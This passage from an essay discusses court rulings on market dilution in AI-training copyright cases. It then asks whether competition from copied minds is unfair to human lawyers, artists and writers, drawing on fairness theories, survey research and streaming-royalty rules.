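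Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models. He found the comparison with schoolchildren inapt because teaching children to write does not create a product that lets one person produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. According to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*, he worried that so many books could "dramatically undermine the market" for human work and weaken people's incentive to create it.

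Meta still won. In the passage of the ruling that Barry Sookman (2025) reprints, Chhabria writes that the authors offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Any evidence that a jury could have relied on would have sent the question to trial, and strong enough evidence might have won them the fair use dispute without a trial. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, adds that he expected the harm to vary with the type of work. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for books would be against the public interest. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, he wrote that his ruling meant only that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful.

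### A rival built from the loser's own books

A novelist has no legal complaint when another novelist writes a better romance. The authors who allege dilution can add that the developer copied their books to build the system that now competes with them. If a system trained entirely on books too old for copyright wrote equally popular romances, the authors would lose just as many readers but would have no copyright claim. The wrong they allege is therefore the copying, and they cite the flood of new books as a reason not to excuse it.

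In September 2026 the US Department of Justice urged the judge in a group of cases against OpenAI to reject the dilution argument. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called the argument "deeply flawed" because a model's output is a separate use from its training, so a court should judge it separately. The department also argued that a new book in the same genre does not cause the kind of market harm that matters in copyright if it is not substantially similar to the author's.

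The first reason fits poorly with the rest of the department's case. The department also argued that training is highly transformative, meaning that it gives the copied books a new purpose. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag 2026) quotes a passage in which the department supported this by citing the emails a model can edit and the skits it can write. If useful outputs count in favour of training, it is hard to see why harmful ones should not count against it. The filing also may not reflect a considered view across the government. The Copyright Office had taken the opposite position, and *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn 2026) reported that the filing surprised key agencies.

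The second reason is stronger because it applies the rule in the Gloucester case to books. Sag, a law professor who mostly agrees with the department, adds that Chhabria did not need his remarks on dilution to decide *Kadrey*, and that the parties had not briefed the question.

Sag raises another difficulty in his own *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 romance novels, and the model's books cut each novel's sales from 1,000 copies to 600. If the company had left out any one novel, the model's books would have been just as good, and that novel would still have sold 600 copies. If it had left out all 10,000, the model's books might have been so bad that every novel still sold 1,000 copies. In that case, the copying as a whole caused the loss, but no single author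 can show that copying her own book caused any of it.

Lawyers who lost work to copies would face a similar problem in reverse if hundreds of copiers had each lowered the wage a little. Courts can combine many small claims, but authors who sue would still have to prove what would have happened without the copying. Sag accepts that a narrower harm he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in some cases.

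Authors could avoid much of this difficulty by claiming the licence fee they would have charged. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases, says there is a real market in licences for training. An author who should have received a fee has lost it even if machine-written books take none of her readers. But the fee would not compensate for losses from competition, just as paying one lawyer for the right to copy her would not help the other lawyers whose wages fell.

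### Where the dispute stands

No higher court will review Alsup's comparison in *Bartz* itself, because Anthropic settled with the authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. The appeal described in Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* is about lawyers' fees. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* reported in June 2026 that the authors in *Kadrey* had asked Chhabria for permission to appeal. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, they pointed out that judges had already reached different answers.

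The first appellate ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters' lawsuit against Ross Intelligence. Ross had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research database, to train a competing search engine. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. According to R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), Ross copied 2,243 headnotes, and the appeals court found the use "minimally transformative, at best". The court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory, but Ross had already closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

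Ross, like International News Service, had used a competitor's work to compete with it. But the ruling leaves the authors' question open. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) explains that Ross's system did not generate text and competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. The judges called the case an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. They also stressed that it was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

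The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the OpenAI cases. As of 2 November, he had not decided whether the training was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Outsiders have sent him 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Publishers warn of lost sales and visibility. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answers that copyright law gives *Bridgerton* author Julia Quinn no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her books.

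In California, music publishers say Claude can write songs that compete with the lyrics it learned from. Judge Eumi Lee heard the case on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Chhabria has set a related case against Meta for trial on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). By early December 2026, it seems no appeals court had accepted or rejected market dilution.

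### If the competitors were persons

In all of these AI cases, the judges treated the system as a product. Nobody asked whether Llama was at liberty to write novels, or what it would lose if a court stopped it. Both questions would matter for a copied novelist, who would need to earn a living and would have as much liberty to write as anyone else. In that respect, Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren fits a copied person better than it fits Claude, because a copy is also someone who has learned to write and now competes with other writers.

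Chhabria's reply would still have some force, because he was worried about how many competing books could appear and how fast, and a copier could create a thousand trained novelists in a day. The Gloucester judges considered one new teacher, and we can't tell from the case what they would have thought of 300 arriving in the same week.

Copyright also does not protect the skills that most incumbents rely on. A lawyer may own the wording of a contract she drafted, but she has no copyright in her drafting skill, so she would have no copyright claim if a firm copied a colleague who had learned the same skill. These cases were about books and headnotes, and they do not establish what a court should do if a firm copied her own mind without permission.

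The lack of a legal remedy is also weak evidence that nobody acted wrongly. Bowen worried partly about asking juries to set prices, and Brandeis thought Congress was better placed to write new rules. Someone could share both concerns and still blame the shipowners or International News Service. A court may also grant a remedy even if the rival owed the loser nothing, since it may protect news or books mainly so that people keep producing them for the public's benefit.

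Remedies would also have to change. In a copyright case, an American court can order infringing copies destroyed, but it could not do that to a copied person.

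## What makes competition unfair

A lawyer with no legal claim against copied minds may still think they beat her unfairly. To show this, she has to point to something about how they won, since losing is not enough. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath 2007) offers a way to test such complaints.

Heath admits that competition is bad for competitors. Two sellers who undercut each other both make less money, and if every runner trains harder, the most talented one still wins. By ordinary morality, they should all stop. Society encourages such contests anyway because outsiders benefit. Buyers get lower prices, for example, and everyone else can tell from prices what is scarce. Heath calls a contest healthy if these benefits outweigh what the competitors lose, and he thinks the rules should keep contests healthy.

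A firm may therefore cut its prices or improve its product, but it may not profit from a market failure, which for Heath mainly means pushing costs onto others, exploiting customers' ignorance or using market power. Managers also may not cheat or look for loopholes, even if a rival does. Heath accepts that pressure from a dishonest rival may excuse a firm that gives in, but he doesn't think the pressure makes the conduct right.

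### Copies who pose as strangers

Suppose a client pays two lawyers to check a contract separately, and each misses one serious flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given flaw about one time in a hundred. But if they are recent copies of one mind posing as strangers, they will tend to overlook the same things, and the client may get little more protection than from one lawyer.

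The copies have defrauded the client. They have also taken a fee that an unrelated lawyer could have earned, and on Cornell's view that lawyer has a grievance of her own. If the copies admitted they were related, they would lose this kind of work but could keep the rest, so the wrong is their lie about being related, not the copying.

A firm could mislead clients without saying anything false. For example, it might advertise 300 experienced lawyers and not mention that they were all copied from one person last week. Heath discusses food labelled "now fat free" that never contained any fat. He considers such advertising unethical, even where it is legal, if it works only because customers know less than the seller.

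Such tactics can spread. Heath describes how Hungarian manufacturers in 1994 ground old paint, much of it lead-based, into paprika to improve its colour. So many did it that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves. Honest lineages could come under similar pressure to deceive if clients kept choosing firms that hid how many of their lawyers were copies.

Force is a simpler case. If a lineage sabotaged human lawyers' computers, it would wrong those lawyers directly, just as a human rival would.

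### Costs that somebody else pays

If copiers release waste heat into a river without paying for it, the fish farmer downstream has the main complaint, but the lawyers have one too. Heath points out that a firm that pushes costs onto others can set its prices too low, which pressures its rivals to do the same.

If copiers in the lawyers' town had to pay for the heat, they would make fewer copies and the wage would be 2.67 instead of 2.50. An incumbent who used to earn 5 has lost 2.50, but only 0.17 of that loss comes from the unpaid cost. She would have lost the other 2.33 even if the copiers had paid for everything.

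Copiers could also make others pay to support their copies. A firm might make 300 copies for a busy season and dismiss them when it ended. Unless the town was willing to let them die, it would have to pay 2 for each copy, or 600 in every pay period, until they found other work. The firm would have wronged the taxpayers, and also the copies if it knew when it made them that they would soon have nothing to live on. It could avoid both wrongs by paying a deposit before making them, like the bond Shulman and Bostrom discuss.

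### Prices that are too low or too high

Suppose a lineage hires out its copies for 1.50 each, though each costs 2 to run, and plans to raise the price once the human lawyers have left. If the plan works, those lawyers lose their jobs to rivals who were not really cheaper, and employers pay more later. This is unfair because the lineage is selling at a loss to gain market power. Heath allows aggressive pricing, so he would presumably not object if the copies charged 2.50, which covers their costs.

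This tactic often fails in ordinary markets because competitors come back when prices rise. But a lineage could have hundreds of new copies at work within days, so human lawyers might not dare to return.

A lineage that acts as a cartel, by contrast, helps the incumbents. If one lineage controlled all the copying in the town, it would earn the most by making about 185 copies, because any more would lower the other copies' pay by more than they brought in. The wage would then be about 2.96, whereas independent copiers would continue until there were 525 copies and the wage was 2. Employers could complain that the lineage was keeping workers off the market. The copies might not even need an agreement, since each could predict what the others would charge.

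Heath's rules also apply to incumbents. One of them, according to a review of his later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, is a duty not to seek tariffs or other protectionist measures. By that rule, a human law firm would be competing unfairly if it lobbied for a quota on copies just to keep its fees high.

Heath takes an example of incumbents resisting competition from the film *Chariots of Fire*. British university runners have a tacit agreement not to train very hard, because the most talented will win either way, and they put pressure on an outsider who ignores it. Heath says our sympathies are with the outsider. The first lawyer to make three copies of herself would be in a similar position. Her colleagues would lose, but employers would gain, much as spectators gain from faster races.

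Heath presents his theory as one about managers. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) rejects this limit, arguing that there would be no reason to expect efficient markets if everyone except managers exploited market failures. Without the limit, the theory could also apply to a mind that copies itself.

### Copies who cannot refuse to work

If a firm pays its copies nothing and does not let them leave, the main victims are the copies, but the incumbents lose too. Suppose copies that were free to leave would not work for less than 3, because they want savings and time off as well as electricity. Copying would stop at about 178 copies, with the wage at 3. Firms that could force their copies to work would keep copying until the wage fell to 2, the cost of running a copy. Competition from free copies would have cost an incumbent 2, and forced labour would cost her another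 1. That last 1 matters a great deal, because it takes her wage below the 3 she needs to live on.

Forced labour can be efficient, so Heath's rules for markets do not explain what is wrong with it. But he does not apply those rules inside a firm. He notes that managers often have great power over their subordinates' lives, and holds that they must show much more restraint inside the firm than in the market. A copy that a firm can switch off at any time depends on its managers more than any human employee does.

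The copy may remember agreeing to the work before duplication. That may be a good reason to hold it to a debt, but it is a much weaker reason to keep someone in a job they now want to leave.

The wrong is usually in how the firm treats the copies, not in making them, since it could make the same copies and pay them. But if the firm makes a person in order to force them to work, making the copy is already part of the wrong.

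### A copy of the loser's own mind

Suppose the lawyer keeps a stored copy of her mind at a hospital, and an employee sells it to a firm that makes 300 copies. This is the clearest case in which the copying itself is the wrong.

Her lost wages are a poor measure of that wrong, because copies of a willing colleague would have lowered her wage just as much. She may still lose more than the other lawyers in one respect, since her regular clients chose her because she knows their business, and each copy knows it equally well.

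The clients could complain too, because 300 other people now know their secrets. The copies have perhaps the most serious complaint after the lawyer's. Each remembers being the lawyer and never agreeing to be copied, and learns on waking that someone else has her house and family.

Heath distinguishes firms that really lower their costs from firms that shift them onto others without compensation. By that standard, the firm has taken the result of training that the lawyer paid for, rather than finding a cheaper way to train lawyers.

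It is harder to say that a firm has taken a skill. Suppose a firm copies the mind of a professional's former assistant, with his consent, after he has learned the skill from her. She has a complaint if he promised not to compete with her, or if the firm placed him in her office under false pretences. Otherwise he is like any student who opens a rival practice, and we don't usually think a student needs the teacher's permission to do that.

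### When only some people can copy themselves

Even if all the copies were honest, free and well paid, and their originals had consented, most lawyers might be unable to copy themselves. If this were because one company owned the only scanner and would not let its competitors use it, the company would be acting unfairly toward the people it shut out, since the same review lists avoiding barriers to entry among Heath's rules. Nobody would have broken that rule if scanning were simply expensive.

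*What is Wrong With Winner-Takes-All?* objects instead that winner-takes-all outcomes do not give people what they deserve in most competitions for social goods. A lawyer slightly less skilled than the best in town would normally have somewhat fewer clients. If the best lawyer can make copies of himself, she may have none, though she is as good as before. On this view, the outcome could be wrong even if no copier broke a rule.

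Giving everyone access to copying would equalize opportunity but would not restore anyone's income. If each of the 100 lawyers made three copies, every lawyer and their copies would together earn less than that lawyer had earned alone. Any remaining complaint would have to be about something other than unequal access.

### Hussain's two professors

In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, Hussain (2020) imagines a physics department with two junior professors, each with a 50% chance of a permanent job. At first, each will get a job if they make a significant contribution to the field, whatever the other does. Then the department merges the two jobs into one and promises it to whoever makes the more important contribution. Each still has a 50% chance, but every paper one publishes now damages the other's prospects, and each has a strong reason not to care about that damage.

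Hussain thinks the department has mistreated them both. He does not think unfairness explains why, because neither scheme favours anyone. He still finds the contest worse even when equal results are just as likely under both schemes. Even if the two were close friends and stayed kind to each other, the department would have given them reasons to disregard each other.

Hussain objects to how a scarce good is allocated, not to the scarcity itself. If two patients need the only available kidney, one of them must go without. In a lottery, neither can reduce the other's chances, but if a tennis match decided who got the kidney, each could live only by beating the other.

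Hussain has no objection to ordinary tennis, where the stakes are low and people can stop playing when they like. Competition becomes objectionable when it determines access to important goods, when people cannot easily leave, and when they belong to a group whose members should care how the others do. He believes citizens owe one another this concern over basic goods such as liberty, opportunity and income. His main example is a country where people need a job to afford health care and there are not enough jobs, so each person who finds work threatens somebody else's medical care.

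The lawyers' town could become such a place. A lawyer can still live on slightly less than a wage of 5, but a wage of 2.50 no longer covers her food and rent, and each new lawyer increases the shortfall.

The copies may face a greater danger if a copy that cannot pay for its computer stops running. Hussain has a stricter rule for such cases, which applies to all human beings, not only fellow citizens. Institutions that people cannot easily leave must not give them serious reasons to disregard one another's survival or bodily integrity. If copies are persons, the rule should presumably protect them too. A firm would then violate it by making 100 copies of a mind, keeping the most productive one and switching off the rest, even though each copy had the same chance of being kept.

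Hussain locates the wrong in the institutions and holds that it is done to winners as well as losers. He makes no claim about how individuals should behave within those institutions, so his view doesn't imply that a copier who follows the rules has wronged anyone.

He suggests two remedies. A state can take some goods out of competition, for instance by offering a college place to every student who reaches a set standard. It can also lower the stakes by guaranteeing everyone a minimum and limiting what winners can buy.

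Copying would make the first remedy difficult. In Hussain's example, the government uses the number of young people and the share who usually qualify to predict how many places it will need. But if one qualified lawyer made 300 copies, all of them would qualify too. A guaranteed minimum would be easier to provide, at least for the 100 incumbents. If copies could claim it as well, copiers might have to pay for it in advance, so that nobody made copies just to collect it.

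### How Heath and Hussain could answer each other

Heath could object that Hussain's complaint applies to almost every useful contest. Heath does not want a petrol station owner to ask, before cutting prices, how he would feel if the station across the street did the same. If the owner held back out of sympathy, drivers would pay more. Heath also thinks people can compete hard without becoming enemies, as when a good sport knocks an opponent down during play and helps him up after the whistle.

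Hussain could reply that the competition never ends for someone who needs every fee to pay for rent and medicine. He also denies that benefits to outsiders are enough to justify a competition. He says a hiring scheme that kept women out of positions of authority would be wrong even if it made everyone richer, including the women.

This is a good reply to Heath's test taken alone. If 525 honest and well-treated copies drive the wage down to 2 while the incumbents still need 3, Heath's rules forbid nothing, as long as nobody pollutes the river or controls the market. Endörfer and Larue point out more generally that Heath's approach does not rule out significant harms even under perfect competition.

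Heath acknowledges that no real market meets the conditions for perfect competition, and that once one condition fails anywhere in the economy, meeting the others will not necessarily make the economy more efficient. A copier who follows his rules may therefore not improve efficiency. Heath says the conditions are only guidelines, but Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that the approach cannot be applied outside ideal conditions.

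Hussain's account will not persuade people who think citizens owe each other honesty and fair treatment but not neighbourly concern. The rivalry he describes may also be weaker in large groups. Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, a talk about Hussain's argument, finds that when four people compete, each still has some solidarity with each of the others. In a town with 400 lawyers, the threat to each lawyer comes from the number of competitors. A lawyer who gains a client takes almost nothing from any other, so his colleagues can easily wish him well.

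In practice, the two theories are compatible. Hussain accepts competitive markets if the stakes are moderate, and none of Heath's rules forbids a guaranteed minimum. One of them indirectly supports it. Heath says firms should not oppose rules meant to correct a market failure. The lack of insurance against displacement by copies is such a failure, so a firm that lobbied against a public fund to replace that insurance would be acting unfairly, even if its copying was not wrong.

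### What people judge unfair

For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were fair. In one question, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. A factory nearby closes, other shops start hiring reliable workers at $7, and the owner cuts the employee's wage to $7. Of the 98 people asked, 83% called the cut unfair. Another 125 people heard a version in which the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, and 73% found that acceptable.

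The employer's finances mattered too. When a company was making money, 77% thought it unfair to cut wages by 5% because other good workers would accept less, but 68% thought the cut was acceptable if the company was losing money. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people think workers are entitled to their present wage and firms to their usual profit.

By these standards, a profitable law firm should not halve its human lawyer's pay just because copies would work for less. But it could offer her successor half as much, and it could cut her pay if competition from copies was causing it losses. In all these questions, respondents judged only the employer, not the workers who accepted $7.

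In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) studied whether the cause of job losses affects what people want the government to do about them. In 2018 they gave 5,685 Americans a short news story about a garment factory with 900 workers. In six versions the factory was about to close, each time for a different reason, and in a seventh it was not closing. People then chose whether the government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

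| Version of the story | Share who chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Lower demand | 17% |
| Production moves to France | 25% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 31% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 30% |

Restricting imports is an obvious response to outsourcing but a strange one to automation, so these figures may partly reflect which remedy people thought would work. That is a less likely explanation for the gap between France and Cambodia, because those two stories differed only in the name of the country. Di Tella and Rodrik infer that people care how jobs disappear as well as how many do. The public might therefore react more strongly to copies if it saw them as foreign workers rather than as a new technology.

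*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) compares people's reactions to workers being replaced by robots and by other humans. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people preferred human replacements when they imagined a company replacing other workers, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own jobs. Granulo and colleagues found that robot replacements threaten people's self-worth less than human ones do, but threaten their economic future more.

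A copied lawyer might threaten her competitors both as a person they can compare themselves with and as a rival who can multiply like software. But they might feel less threatened than this suggests. *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the threat to self-worth was also smaller when the human replacements relied on technology such as artificial intelligence.

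### Why these judgments do not settle the question

Di Tella and Rodrik asked what the government should do, and Granulo and colleagues measured what people prefer. Neither study shows that anyone has wronged the person who loses the job. Kahneman and colleagues asked about fairness, but they say their results only describe opinion. In their view, people judge a wage cut against the present wage because that wage is normal, which does not mean it is just. People may come to accept terms they first thought unfair. If copies kept wages at 2.50 for a generation, workers might come to see 2.50 as the fair wage.

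People's judgments also depend on how a case is worded. In another pair of questions from the Canadian survey, 62% thought it unfair for a company to cut pay by 7% when there was no inflation. Only 22% thought it unfair to raise pay by 5% when inflation was 12%, although workers lost about the same amount of purchasing power either way.

The descriptions can also leave out people who gain. The photocopying question includes the closure of a factory, but not what a job at $7 an hour would mean to one of its former workers. A survey about copies could have the same flaw if it described only what the human lawyer lost.

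People's strong objection to cutting a current employee's wage may still point to a real duty. She has probably chosen her home and taken on debts with that wage in mind, and her employer knows it, so he may owe her warning or a gradual cut instead of a sudden one. But this would not show that the copiers owed her anything, because she was not relying on any arrangement with them.

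## Lost audiences, cultural influence and votes

Unlike an employee whose pay falls, a poet who gives her poems away loses no income she relied on if her readers leave her for copied poets. Her loss may not be pecuniary, and the usual reasons for tolerating pecuniary losses may not apply to it.

She may be losing readers' attention, her rank among poets, or a shared culture in which people care about poems like hers. Each of these losses works differently, and so does the loss of votes.

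### Readers who leave a free poem

Readers have only so many hours of attention, but they decide for themselves how to spend them. The poet can still write as many poems as before, so the copies have not damaged her work the way factory smoke dirties washing. Her former readers also gain, since they presumably prefer the new poems. Her loss resembles the lawyer's in these respects.

But one argument that worked for the lawyer does not work for the poet. Pigou's canal company would have cut its price and kept the load if it had stood to lose more than its customer gained, but a poet who charges nothing has no price to cut. Suppose a reader's preference for the copy's poems is worth 10 cents a week to him, and the poet would give $5 a week to keep him. He will still leave. She could pay him to stay, but she does not want a reader who stays for the money. Unless the copy values the reader about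 as much as she does, the change does more harm than good.

A flood of new poems can also make good ones harder to find. If a reader has to look through 20 poems instead of two to find one he likes, he loses time that nobody else gains. That part of the effect is a technological externality, like congestion on a road.

Uploading many works does not guarantee an audience, however. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

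Copied musicians might do much better than AI-generated tracks do now. Deezer keeps those tracks out of its recommendations, which probably reduces their streams. Their sound may not be the obstacle, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI songs from a real one in a blind test. A copied musician could also give interviews and build a following, as the original did.

### How a streaming service divides its royalties

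On a streaming service, attention does bring in money, and how much an artist loses to copies depends on how the service pays. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $10 into a royalty fund, for a total of $1,000, and each plays 10 tracks. Many services divide the fund according to each artist's share of all plays, so an artist with 100 of the 1,000 plays gets $100. If copies' songs attract another 1,000 plays from the same subscribers, she still has 100 plays but gets only $50.

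A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose all of the artist's plays come from 10 fans who listen to nobody else, and the additional plays come from the other 90 subscribers, who leave the copies' music on while they work. Her fans' $100 would still go to her, so in this case her loss is caused by pooling the fees.

The second rule does not protect her if her own listeners also play the copies. Suppose every subscriber plays 10 tracks, one of them hers, then adds 10 plays of copies' songs. Her share of each fee falls from a tenth to a twentieth, and she gets $50 under either rule. If the additional plays instead come from 100 new subscribers, the fund doubles and she loses nothing.

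| Who plays the copies' songs | Artist's pay from a pooled fund | Artist's pay from each listener's own fee |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 subscribers who never play her | $50 | $100 |
| All 100 subscribers, who also play her | $50 | $50 |
| 100 new subscribers | $100 | $100 |

When the artist gets $50 for 100 plays, the payment per play has halved, so her loss does come from a lower price. But subscribers still pay the same amount, whereas a lawyer's clients would pay less. The missing $50 goes to whoever receives the royalties on the copies' songs, much as copies with equal shares in a fixed fund take money from the original claimants.

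Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, propose that artists receive at least what their exclusive listeners paid. The pooled fund breaks this rule when it gives the artist $50 of her fans' $100. They think pooling made sense when services could not divide each fee separately, but that services now have good reason to divide fees that way. They also describe Alaei and colleagues' case for pooling, which is that it pays more to artists whose listeners play a lot of music, and a service that needs those artists may not be profitable without it.

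Switching to user-centric payouts might not move much money between today's artists. Music In Africa's *Study reveals 'limited impact' with user-centric streaming payouts* reports French research finding that the top 10 artists' share of royalties would fall from 9.3% to 7.7%. The rule matters more when someone can generate plays cheaply. In the example, a cheat who opened one account for $10 and played his own song 1,000 times would collect $505 from the pooled fund, but under user-centric payouts he could get back at most his $10. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, still defends pooling, because each fake play makes the next one worth less and a service that catches enough of them can make cheating unprofitable.

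Deezer does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks had 3% of streams, and Deezer removed the 85% of these that were fraudulent, an artist who would have earned $100 without AI tracks would get about $99.54. This assumes that people play AI tracks in addition to human ones. If people play AI tracks instead, the artist also loses listeners, and a different payment rule may not help.

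### Places that only one person can hold

A poet can keep all her readers and still lose her place as the best-known poet in town. Only one poet could hold that place, even if copied minds wrote a thousand times as many poems. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called such goods positional. He argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction or for leading positions.

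The economist Robert Frank uses the term more broadly, for goods that people value largely by comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But most would rather have four weeks' holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little time off because they are all trying to get ahead of one another.

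Copying could lead to a similar race. Suppose 100 equally good novelists compete for a prize, so each has a 1% chance. If one of them makes three copies, who also enter, the chance that one of those four wins is about 3.9%. If all 100 novelists do the same, each group of four has a 1% chance, and each individual has only 0.25%. Anyone who made copies just to win the prize has gained nothing. But the race isn't a complete waste, because readers have 300 more novelists to choose from and the copies may enjoy their lives.

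Loss of rank therefore partly resembles both kinds of externality. One person's loss is another's gain, as with a pecuniary externality, but it affects the loser directly rather than through prices. The winners can't give first place back and still be ahead, although they could offer money instead.

Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, argues that many such effects count as harm under Mill's principle. When richer families buy bigger houses, for example, other parents may have to spend more than they can afford to live near a school of average quality. Frank is more cautious about people who only feel worse, because they may get used to it and government help might encourage complaints. By that standard, a musician who needs a place on the chart to get concert bookings has a stronger case than a poet who only wants to be first.

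Where the harm is serious enough to justify interfering, Frank prefers taxes to bans, because a tax still lets the people who care most about a purchase make it. *Cardinal Sins?* adds that limiting a contest for status need not benefit everyone, since the rich may end up worse off. A lineage of copied minds that was winning most of the prizes could also end up worse off under such limits.

A chart or prize committee could protect uncopied artists' rank without stopping anybody from writing or listening. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 60% of streaming users think fully AI-generated tracks should not appear in major charts alongside human music. Excluding copied musicians would be harder to justify if they are persons. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence.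 A chart that listed only one song per lineage would come closer to respecting that principle, because an uncopied human would face the same limit.

### When people leave a shared culture

A shared culture is different from an audience because its members provide it for one another. Suppose 1,000 people speak a minority language, and each gets a benefit worth one cent a day from every other speaker, or $9.99 a day in total. Copies produce so many good books, films and songs in the majority language that 500 of the speakers, who also know that language, switch to it because they now get $10.50 a day from the majority culture. Each of them gains 51 cents a day. The 500 who speak only the minority language each lose $5 a day, because they have 500 fewer people to talk to.

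The people who switch gain $255 a day in total, and those who stay lose $2,500. The switching does not cause this loss through a change in prices, and most of the loss is not a gain to anyone else. It is therefore a technological externality, even though the copies have only given people something they prefer.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka made the best-known liberal case for protecting minority cultures in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that freedom depends on having meaningful options, and that people's own culture provides those options and helps them judge their worth. Most people find it hard to move to another culture, and a minority can lose its own if the majority outbids it for land or outvotes it on schools and official languages. Kymlicka therefore defended special rights to language, land and self-government, to put minorities on an equal footing with the majority.

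Jeremy Waldron had criticised an earlier version of this argument in "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992). He agreed that people need stories and roles to choose from, but not that these must all come from one culture, since many people live well with a mixture. He also thought that cultures survive by changing as they meet others, so a government that tries to preserve one may take away its ability to adapt.

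Waldron's argument fits the 500 bilingual speakers, who have found a life they prefer. It is less convincing for the other 500, who may be too old to learn a new language. But Kymlicka's argument would not justify stopping the bilingual speakers from leaving, because he defended protecting a group from outsiders and opposed restricting its own members. His argument could justify public money for schools and theatres in the minority language, and perhaps a tax on copiers to pay for them.

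Copying could also help a minority culture. Three hundred copies of a Welsh-speaking poet would add 300 fluent speakers in a day. Other speakers might dislike having so much of their literature come from one mind. But Kymlicka distinguished a culture's survival from its character at any particular time, which its members are free to change, and the copies would presumably be members.

### One mind repeated a million times

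The usual answer to a writer who has lost her audience is that she never had a right to one, any more than a lawyer has a right to her clients. Readers who prefer a copied writer therefore take away nothing they owed her.

One reply is that a million copies persuading the public is not the same as a million people agreeing. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the 101 are recent copies who all reason the same way, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A reader who counted them as 101 separate opinions would be misled in the same way as the client whose two lawyers were copies of one mind.

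This reply supports a complaint by readers, particularly if the copies hide that they are related, but it doesn't show that a rival writer has a right to be read. It is also weaker for copies who have lived apart for years, because they may come to disagree, while a million ordinary people may all have taken their opinion from the same newspaper.

Labels would help readers judge how much independent support an opinion has. Without labels, people may not notice the difference. In the survey of listeners, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but Wendel reports that about 57% of people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. Eighty percent of respondents wanted labels. Labelled copies would still be free to speak, though some might not want to reveal how they were created.

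The amount of speech can be a problem even when everyone knows its source. If a town council gives each resident three minutes at a public meeting, 300 copies can take 15 hours. Other residents then lose their chance to speak, which is different from speaking and failing to persuade. The council could reasonably ask copies who agree to choose one speaker, as it might ask of any large group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related minds might share some rights and responsibilities, including a reputation.

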